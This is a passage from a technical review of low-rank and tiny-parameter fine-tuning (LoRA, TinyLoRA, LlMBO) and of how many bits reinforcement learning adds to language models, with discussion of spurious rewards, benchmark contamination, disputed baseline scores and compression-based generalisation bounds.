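Two replications support the main result. Hugging Face's guide to *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 500-step run on SmolLM3-3B in which the training reward of a rank-1 adapter followed that of full fine-tuning when the adapter's learning rate was ten times as high. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small amounts of data, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, with learning rates that again differed by a factor of about ten. By April 2026, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* was repeating the information argument to explain LoRA's success in reinforcement learning.

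Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, disagree. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, and averaged its accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 |
| Rank 1 | 40.5 |
| Rank 8 | 42.3 |
| Rank 16 | 43.9 |
| Rank 32 | 42.5 |
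| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs more capacity than rank 1 provides. The information argument makes that unlikely, and their learning rate for LoRA may instead have been too low. They used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning and tried only lower alternatives for LoRA, although other experiments found that it needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. The differences are also small compared with the effect of other choices. Switching from DAPO, their usual training algorithm, to plain GRPO lowered the rank-32 adapter's score from 42.5 to 40.5, the same score as with rank 1.

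The most detailed test of rank since then has the opposite outcome at the low end. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, passing through them once. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 77.3 |

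Rank 1 did as well as anything else, but its lead over full fine-tuning means little because full fine-tuning varied by about 7.6 points between random seeds. A rank-128 adapter can represent everything that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse at high rank must come from the optimisation. Larger batches made the collapse worse, and at twice the batch size even rank 64 fell to 8.7%. Kazakov and Javat used one training recipe for all ranks, and say that tuning it for each rank could change where the collapse occurs. Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

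In Kazakov and Javat's experiment, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on logic puzzles. After training on 10,000 puzzles, a rank-8 adapter solved 11.8% of new ones and a fully fine-tuned model solved 19.1%, in a single run of each. Training scored eight answers per puzzle, which supplied at most 80,000 bits of information, and the adapter had 22 million parameters, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. The result is evidence that an adapter can learn a task less well than full fine-tuning even when it has far more capacity than the task requires.

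## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning with updates of a few bytes

If a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, even a rank-1 adapter with 3 million numbers is far larger than reinforcement learning should need. Some researchers have measured how reinforcement learning changes the weights when the update is unrestricted. Others have cut the number of trained parameters to almost none, and one model still improved.

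### What unrestricted reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which they defined to include preference-tuning methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

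They then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well on the tests, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched those from the unrestricted runs. This doesn't save compute, because one has to finish the full run to learn which weights to update. The sets of weights changed in runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

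Rounding explains much of this sparsity. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. A typical training step in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) moves a weight by about 0.000003. *AuroraRL* (2026) recorded single steps of Qwen3-8B at 32 bits and found that only 1.27% of the weights that had moved still differed after rounding to 16 bits. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tested five kinds of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight model and found that 99.3 to 99.4% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one copy of the model to the next. It also found that the sparsity came from the conversion to 16 bits, not from the update itself. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small steps add up until they change the 16-bit values.

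*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected the earlier measurement of how many weights change over a whole training run. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This test can miss real changes in weights below about 0.002, where neighbouring 16-bit values are closer together than that. With a stricter comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6 to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but more than the earlier figures suggested. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

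They still reject rounding as the whole explanation, because a 32-bit master copy would have accumulated small steps in a consistent direction. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, also changed overlapping sets of weights. In one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained model influences which weights receive the larger changes, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

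The training data also affects how many weights change. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. Sparse updates therefore seem to come from training on text that the model already finds likely, whatever the training method. These comparisons aren't well controlled, because many of the models are public releases with unknown training settings, and the learning rate alone can change the result.

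### Sparse, low-rank and low-information updates

The sparse updates have nearly full rank. In four models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank was 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. This is strict rank, which Altaf showed is also close to the maximum for noise.

Testing the model's behavior gives a very different answer. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and scales it up to the size of the whole update. If that direction holds 4% of the update's energy, it is multiplied by five. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model rebuilt this way reasons almost as well as the fully trained one, and adding more directions makes almost no difference. So an update can have full rank even though a rank-1 version works almost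 as well.

Sparsity and low rank don't imply each other, and neither is the same as low information. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is sparse but has full rank. A matrix filled with ones has no zeros but has rank 1. Both contain very little information, since a short sentence describes each completely.

A sparse update can still contain a lot of information. If the changed positions follow no pattern, specifying which 20% of 7 billion weights changed takes about 5 billion bits, not counting the new values. Even if only 0.6% changed, as in a single training step, the positions alone take about 370 million bits. Finding out how few bits reinforcement learning needs requires restricting the training itself.

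### How TinyLoRA works

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can train as few as one number. It has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a frozen weight matrix *W* and keep the two strongest directions. *V* contains the two input directions, *U* the two output directions, and Σ their strengths.
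2. Place a small 2 by 2 matrix *R* between these parts. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of *R* directly.
3. Build *R* instead as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices *P*ᵢ, and train only the weights *v*ᵢ of that sum.
4. Use the same list *v* for several weight matrices, or for all of them.

The method therefore adds the following update to each matrix:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

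Here *u* is the length of the list. *W* already contains the part *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the update turns this into *U*Σ(*I* + *R*)*V*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix. Training therefore only recombines the matrix's responses to its two strongest input patterns. If all the entries of *v* are zero, the result is the base model. If only one number is trained, it adjusts every matrix in the network.

Ordinary LoRA updates can't be this small, because even at rank 1 they need a full column and a full row for each matrix. LoRA-XS needs at least one number per matrix, or 560 for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with 80 layers of seven matrices. Sharing *v* between matrices removes this minimum.

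TinyLoRA is closely related to the intrinsic-dimension experiments of 2018 and 2020, but its random map follows the strongest directions of the base model. A receiver with the base model, the code and the random seed can recompute everything except *v*. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

Morris and colleagues also tested how best to use so few numbers. Keeping two directions worked slightly better than one, but keeping more made results worse, perhaps because *v* became harder to train. For a fixed total, it was better to give each matrix fewer numbers and share them among fewer matrices. Storing the numbers at 32 bits gave better results per byte than storing twice as many at 16 bits.

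### What 13 numbers achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, and the GSM8K word problems. Training passed three times through 7,500 problems and scored four sampled answers to each, for a total of 90,000 scores. At one bit per score, this is over 400 times what 13 numbers at 16 bits can hold. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of update and report the best, averaged over three random seeds. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

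| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Training a single number added about 4 points. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning recovered 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and with 13 it recovered about three quarters. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

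They argue that supervised fine-tuning has to reproduce every token of a given solution, with no signal for which parts matter, so a tiny update uses up its capacity on wording. In reinforcement learning, the score indicates what matters, and irrelevant differences between the sampled answers cancel out over many samples.

This is plausible, but the two methods also trained on different text. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions from a dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, such training changed about as small a share of the weights as reinforcement learning did, which makes this a serious concern. Training the 13 numbers by supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap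 is due to the method rather than the text.

A second experiment trained on harder problems and tested the models on six sets of mathematics questions. These are the average for all six and the scores on four of them:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
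| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 37.1 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On the average, 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 numbers recovered 87%.

Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of peak performance, and the smallest updates improved only the larger models. In the 3-billion-weight model, training 16 numbers recovered 29% of the average gain. Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of numbers may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights, but they didn't test models of that size. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model with extra training on mathematics, recovered only 29% of its gain with 196 numbers.

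Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 numbers (1 kilobyte) and barely improved with fewer than five.

### A search without gradients

With so few numbers to set, one can also search for good values by trial. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) did this for one to eight TinyLoRA numbers, using a method they call LlMBO. LlMBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and uses that model to choose where to measure next.

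LlMBO picks a candidate list *v*, loads it into the language model and counts how many of 256 training problems the model solves. It then updates its estimate of how the success rate depends on *v* and picks the next candidate from a promising region. The search stays within the distance that GRPO could have covered with its learning rate and number of steps. The method needs no gradients, so it uses only as much memory as running the model and about 30% of GRPO's training computation.

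Kulkarni and colleagues compared it with GRPO on ten models. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, from four trained numbers in the six models with 7 or 8 billion weights that had no instruction tuning. The accuracies are averages over four answers sampled at temperature 1, which means that the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities:

| Model | GSM8K, start | GRPO | LlMBO | MATH-500, start | GRPO | LlMBO |
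|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9 | +6.9 | +9.8 | 43.5 | +6.9 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.4 | +11.2 | +16.5 | 44.9 | +8.5 | +12.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.5 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 5.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 3.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.2 | −1.8 | −1.1 | 10.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Only the Qwen models improved much. An update of four numbers did almost nothing for the other four models, which were three general models from different developers and one specialised in mathematics. Neither method produced a gain distinguishable from noise in the instruction-tuned Qwen models. The two methods did about equally well on sampled answers from the two Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights.

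GRPO probably did not cause the failures on models other than Qwen, because a completely different search method did no better. For these models, the small random subspace probably contains little improvement. Even for Qwen, results varied widely between random seeds, because a given subspace may or may not contain a good setting. LlMBO's advantage over GRPO faded at about eight numbers, and it generally did worse than GRPO with 64 or 256.

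When LlMBO optimised the accuracy of greedy answers, in which the model always picks the most probable token, it passed GRPO's final score after about 2,000 answers on average, while a typical GRPO run generated 101,000. Those 2,000 answers covered about eight candidates, each of which returned a count between 0 and 256, or about 8 bits. About 64 bits of feedback were therefore enough to match GRPO's final score, although GRPO's average gain in this comparison was only about one point.

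### The starting scores

The TinyLoRA paper gives inconsistent scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, so it is unclear how much training the 13 numbers improved the model. The score is 76% in the GSM8K experiment but 88.2% in the table for the six tests. The final score of 91% is a gain of 15 points from the lower figure but only 3 from the higher one. Compared with the higher figure, the 83% from supervised fine-tuning would be a loss.

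The smaller model has the same problem. Morris and colleagues report that one of their smallest updates raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by more than 10 points to 70%, so its untrained score must have been below 60%. But their table for the six tests gives the untrained score as 76.0%.

The untrained row for the 7B model may also describe the plain Qwen2.5-7B instead of the instruction-tuned version. Morris and colleagues copied it, along with the row for full training, from an earlier project called SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained models without instruction tuning. Using greedy decoding, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the plain Qwen2.5-7B at 88.0 on GSM8K, 64.0 on MATH-500 and 30.0 on AMC 2023, another of the six tests. The copied row lists 88.2, 64.6 and 30.0. If it does belong to the plain model, part of the rise in the average from 40.3 to 50.1 comes from Qwen's instruction tuning,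 not from the 13 numbers.

The results for instruction-tuned models suggest the same thing. In the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, the Instruct model gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500 even with ordinary LoRA, while the TinyLoRA table reports a 10-point gain from training 13 numbers. One group limited answers to 1,024 tokens and the other to 3,072, so this comparison isn't decisive.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one when measured properly. Changing the prompt format, sampling temperature, length limit or method of extracting the final answer can raise a score without any training. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches the model to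 cope with an awkward test format, it hasn't added any reasoning ability.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that putting MATH-500 questions into Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of the Qwen models without instruction tuning. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

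The decoding method matters just as much. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when sampling at temperature 1 and 88.0% with greedy decoding. Training four numbers raised the sampled score by 7 to 10 points and lowered the greedy score by more than 1 point, as would be expected if the update mostly made the model's most likely tokens even more likely. Lowering the temperature, a single number outside the model, raises the sampled score more than this training did.

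More decisive choices can't fully explain the gains, because LlMBO also raised greedy scores, by 2.4 points for the same model on MATH-500 and by 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K. Something about Qwen makes it unusually easy to steer. Llama 3.1-8B also scored far higher with greedy answers (43.9%) than with sampled ones (14.5%), but adjusting four numbers closed almost none of that gap.

### Random rewards and memorised problems

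In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so such information can't explain a gain nearly three quarters as large as the one from correct rewards. Training did strengthen the model's habit of reasoning by writing code without running it, raising the share of answers that did this from 65% to over 90%. The same random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

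Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can change in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 hits the limits at 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which never applies because a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates may therefore favour tokens the model already considers likely.

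Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this clipping bias is too weak to be a useful training signal. Clipping made the model's answers more uniform, but that alone didn't make them better. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced by accident. They also saw gains in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen-Math.

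Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama 3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any problems from LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with an analysis of the network's layers, reporting that training with false rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

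The plain Qwen2.5-7B had memorised less, but still a good deal. Its rates of exact completion can be set beside the gains from the TinyLoRA table:

| Test | Problems completed word for word | Gain, 13 numbers | Gain, 196 numbers | Gain, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2% | +10.0 | +12.0 | +13.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | +12.7 | +13.4 | +16.7 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | +1.4 | +11.4 | +12.9 |

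With 13 numbers, the model improved strongly only on the two tests it had partly memorised. This fits the idea that a very small update mainly helps the model recall what it has memorised. But there are only three tests, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the starting scores are doubtful. With 196 numbers, the model also improved strongly on Minerva Math, so memorisation can't explain all of the gain. Wu and colleagues didn't check GSM8K for memorisation, and the result in the TinyLoRA paper's title is based on that test.

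Contamination doesn't explain every gain from random rewards either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on synthetic problems. It compared two versions of the same 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Both were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. The difference must come from the models, since everything else was the same.

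In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best run overstates the typical gain, and picking it by its accuracy also uses up to 5 bits of information about the right answers, which the rewards didn't supply.

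The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the dispute as still open in October 2026 and notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It adds that the original gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

None of these experiments used an update as small as TinyLoRA's, so they don't show that random rewards would have worked at that size. Morris and colleagues don't report training the 13 numbers with random rewards, which would test this directly.

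### Whether the knowledge was already there

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary mathematical knowledge and that the 26-byte update only had to change its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Longer answers are known to help on mathematics problems, and in their experiments larger updates tended to produce both longer answers and higher rewards. Longer answers can't be the only way to improve, because Kulkarni and colleagues saw gains in Qwen with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

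In all the competing explanations, the update relies on something the model learned in pretraining. They disagree about whether it fixes the format, makes choices more decisive, lengthens the answers or helps the model recall memorised solutions. Which explanation is right affects what the 26 bytes measure, because a small update that switches on a general skill is a more important finding than one that corrects a formatting habit.

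The OLMo experiments provide the best evidence that a model can have an unused skill. Mao and colleagues found two versions of the model that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. A small update can have a much larger effect on one model than on another that scored the same before training, so the size of an update is a poor measure of how much the model had to know already.

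All the TinyLoRA results concern mathematics, where pretraining data are plentiful and a program can check the answers. Morris and colleagues say the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

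## 2026: the shortest descriptions of a learned behavior, in bits

TinyLoRA's 26-byte figure leaves out the program that applies the 13 numbers to the model, and some of the 16 bits per number may be unnecessary. Three studies from 2026 give more careful counts. In February, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of whole programs that adapt a model to a task. In July, Zhu, Alur and Kang, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed very small updates to prove that the trained models do well on new problems. In November, David and colleagues measured how far an ordinary LoRA adapter can be compressed before it loses its effect. Most of the results lie between a few thousand and tens of millions of bits, and much of that spread comes from differing definitions.

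### Program length and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The aim of the February study was to make the superficial alignment hypothesis testable. The hypothesis is that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after training a pretrained model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. Later supporters cited adapters with very few parameters, or prompts that produce the same behavior without training.

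Critics reply that performance keeps improving long after a model should have picked up the format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that scores on skills such as mathematics and coding follow a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, similar to pretraining scaling laws. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and there is no obvious way to compare 1,000 examples with a million parameters.

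Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert everything to program length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

*T* is the task, defined by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. δ is the score to reach, θ is the pretrained model, and *P*_θ is a program that can read the model's weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but need only a short one with access to it. The definition sets no threshold for "short" or for a good score, so the results are a curve of score against length.

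The information a model contains about a task is the number of bits by which access to the model reduces the length of the shortest program for the task. Apart from a constant, this number can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model, because a program without access to the model could always include that description. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using this reduction to judge the release of model weights, since publishing a model doesn't make a harmful task easier if the model hardly shortens the program for it. They measured only the program length with a model because there is no good way to estimate the length without one.

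They built three kinds of program. A prompting program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question. A training program contains more examples. It decompresses one batch, takes a training step on it, repeats this with each remaining batch, and then answers questions with the resulting model. An adapter program contains the weights of a trained LoRA adapter. In the first two kinds, the language model compresses the text, so examples it predicts well take up little space. Prompting was best at the shortest lengths, training on a subset of the data at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

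### What 4,358 bits contain

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight version's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "use only lowercase", required slightly more than 10 million bits.

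Most of the code in the two short programs is plain Python. A script that runs the base model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, and the two programs are only 1,406 and 1,040 bits longer. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits, so if both programs use prompts, as most of the shortest ones do, their compressed prompts account for only 654 and 288 bits. Coding style matters at this scale, since shortening a 17-letter variable name to one letter saves 128 bits per occurrence.

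An empty prompt gives a base model no indication that it should solve a word problem, or of where the scoring program looks for the answer. A few examples supply both. Much of the jump from below 30% to 72.2% is therefore probably a change of format, as the hypothesis predicts. Raising the same model's score another 6 points, to 78.4%, took a program of 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. This is compatible with the critics' power law. The definition includes a target score because a short program gets most of the score and the rest takes far more information.

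Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by storing a few batches of examples together with trained weights that set how strongly each batch changes each layer. This didn't beat the simpler methods, and they couldn't tell whether the existing programs were already close to the shortest possible or the idea was poor.

Post-training made the programs much shorter. The pretrained 7B Olmo 3 needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, while the post-trained version's scores hardly changed once the program was longer than about 10,000 bits. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of 50 billion bits, which is every weight at 16 bits. The post-trained version reached 82.8%.

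Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval. The programs are therefore shorter partly because the models already contain some of the information the programs would otherwise have to supply.

### Updates small enough to give a guarantee

Zhu, Alur and Kang counted bits for a different reason. Like Aghajanyan and colleagues, they wanted to show that a model with a small update has learned a general skill and not just its training problems.

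Suppose first that someone picks an update before seeing any problems and tests it on *m* random ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*mt*²). Training picks the update after seeing the problems, so the guarantee has to cover every update that training might have picked. One can allow each update with a *C*-bit description a share 2^(−*C*) of the total failure probability δ. Setting exp(−2*mt*²) equal to δ · 2^(−*C*) and solving for *t* gives a penalty that grows with the square root of *C*/*m*. The full bound adds a few corrections:

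$$\text{true} \ge \text{measured} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}$$

The term 2 ln *C* accounts for marking where the description ends. The factor with *n*, the number of sampled answers per problem, allows for randomness in the model's answers. The last term is needed because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of *m*₀ = 4,096 problems instead of all of them. They set δ to 0.05.

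For mathematics, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. The main square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5355 + 18 + 4}{2 \times 456{,}285}} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 7,726 bits. With 64 answers per problem this becomes 8.6 points, and measuring on a sample brings the total to 10.9. The 48 million bits of the rank-1 adapter that Thinking Machines used would give a penalty of about 680 points, which guarantees nothing.

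### How the updates became so small

The bound depends only on the final update and its accuracy, so the search for that update can use any number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR. They then used the resulting model as the teacher for a student with a much smaller update. They trained the student by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. The student's TinyLoRA update had 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total.

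They then rounded every number to one of five values and compressed the resulting list. Five equally common values would take 2.3 bits per number. In the programming and general-knowledge updates, more than 80% of the numbers had the same value, close to zero, and the average fell below 1 bit. The file also contains the five values at 16 bits each, plus 4 bits for the choice of five levels from ten options. The formula gives these penalties for the four domains:

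| Domain | Training problems | Update (bits) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The compressed students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the base model. When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA numbers directly by reinforcement learning rather than by distillation, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't find the best solution that a small update can hold, so the scores in the original TinyLoRA experiments may understate what is possible with a few numbers.

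The count excludes the base model, the code and the seed for the random matrices, as in the original TinyLoRA experiments. Zhu and colleagues fixed all three before training, so the bound still holds, but excluding them makes the numbers smaller than program lengths, which include the script.

### What the guarantee adds

The largest gain, on database queries, may come partly from learning the answer format. The model had to explore a database over several turns and put its final query between a particular pair of tags, and a query in the wrong format counted as a failure. The base model scored about 4% and the student 64%. The low base score suggests that the base model often failed to follow this protocol, in which case part of the 7,987 bits encodes where to put the answer. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the base model's failures were due to format. Students trained in the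 other three domains had guaranteed accuracies below 13% on this task, but they could have lacked either the format or the skill.

The bound also assumes that the problems are independent, but the 2.5 million database questions cover only 16,583 databases. The guarantee is therefore more convincing for new questions about those databases than for questions about new databases.

Certifying a model this way is roundabout. Each training stage took 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. Testing the finished student on 4,096 problems not used in its training would give a guarantee with a penalty of only 2.4 points, without compression. Zhu and colleagues use this simpler bound when they test a student outside its own domain. The more lasting result is that a few thousand bits can hold most of what reinforcement learning added in four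 quite different domains.

### The behavioral rate of an ordinary adapter

David and colleagues start from a finished LoRA adapter of normal size and compress it without retraining. They compare three losses on held-out data: *L*₀ for the base model, *L*_raw for the model with the full adapter, and *L*ᵣ for the model with an adapter compressed to *r* bits per number:

$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}} \qquad\qquad R^* = \min\{\,r : \text{Retain}(r) \ge 0.9\,\}$$

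If the adapter lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60 and its compressed version gets 0.64, the compressed version retains 90% of the gain. The behavioral rate *R*\* is the smallest measured size at which the compressed version retains 90%, in bits per number of the original adapter. A rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million numbers.

The result depends on the compression method. These are the shares of the accuracy gain on GSM8K that survived in Mistral-7B:

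| Method | Bits per number | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises weight error, may drop rows | 0.98 | 2.6% |
| Minimises weight error, keeps all rows | 1.03 | 85.9% |
| Plain rounding, 1 bit | 1.02 | 85.7% |
| Plain rounding, 2 bits | 1.97 | 98.6% |
| Plain rounding, 3 bits | 2.84 | 99.8% |

The first method destroys the adapter despite having a slightly lower weight error than plain 1-bit rounding. As the second row shows, the method reduced the total error by removing whole rows of small numbers, and the model's behavior depended on some of them. An error's position matters as well as its size. Using fewer bits in the last third of the layers did the most damage, although the update was about equally large throughout the network.

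David and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of training steps, the rate rose as the number of different examples grew from 2,000 to 32,000. Training for sixteen times as many steps on the same examples lowered it. These results help separate the effect of more data from that of larger updates, which increased together in the earlier work on compressing full updates.

Still, the rate is a poor measure of information content. In one experiment, the model learned to match each of 128 items with one of 16 labels. The matches contain 128 × 4 = 512 bits if each label is an independent random choice, but only 4 bits if a single choice determines them all. An estimate based on how well the model predicted the labels during training ranked five such datasets correctly by information content and came within a factor of 3.5 of the true values. The behavioral rates did not follow the same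 order.

A simple rule describes the rate much better. Let α₉₀ be the lowest strength at which the uncompressed adapter still keeps 90% of its gain, and γ the strength that remains after 1-bit rounding. Then

$$R^* \approx \frac{\alpha_{90}}{\gamma}$$

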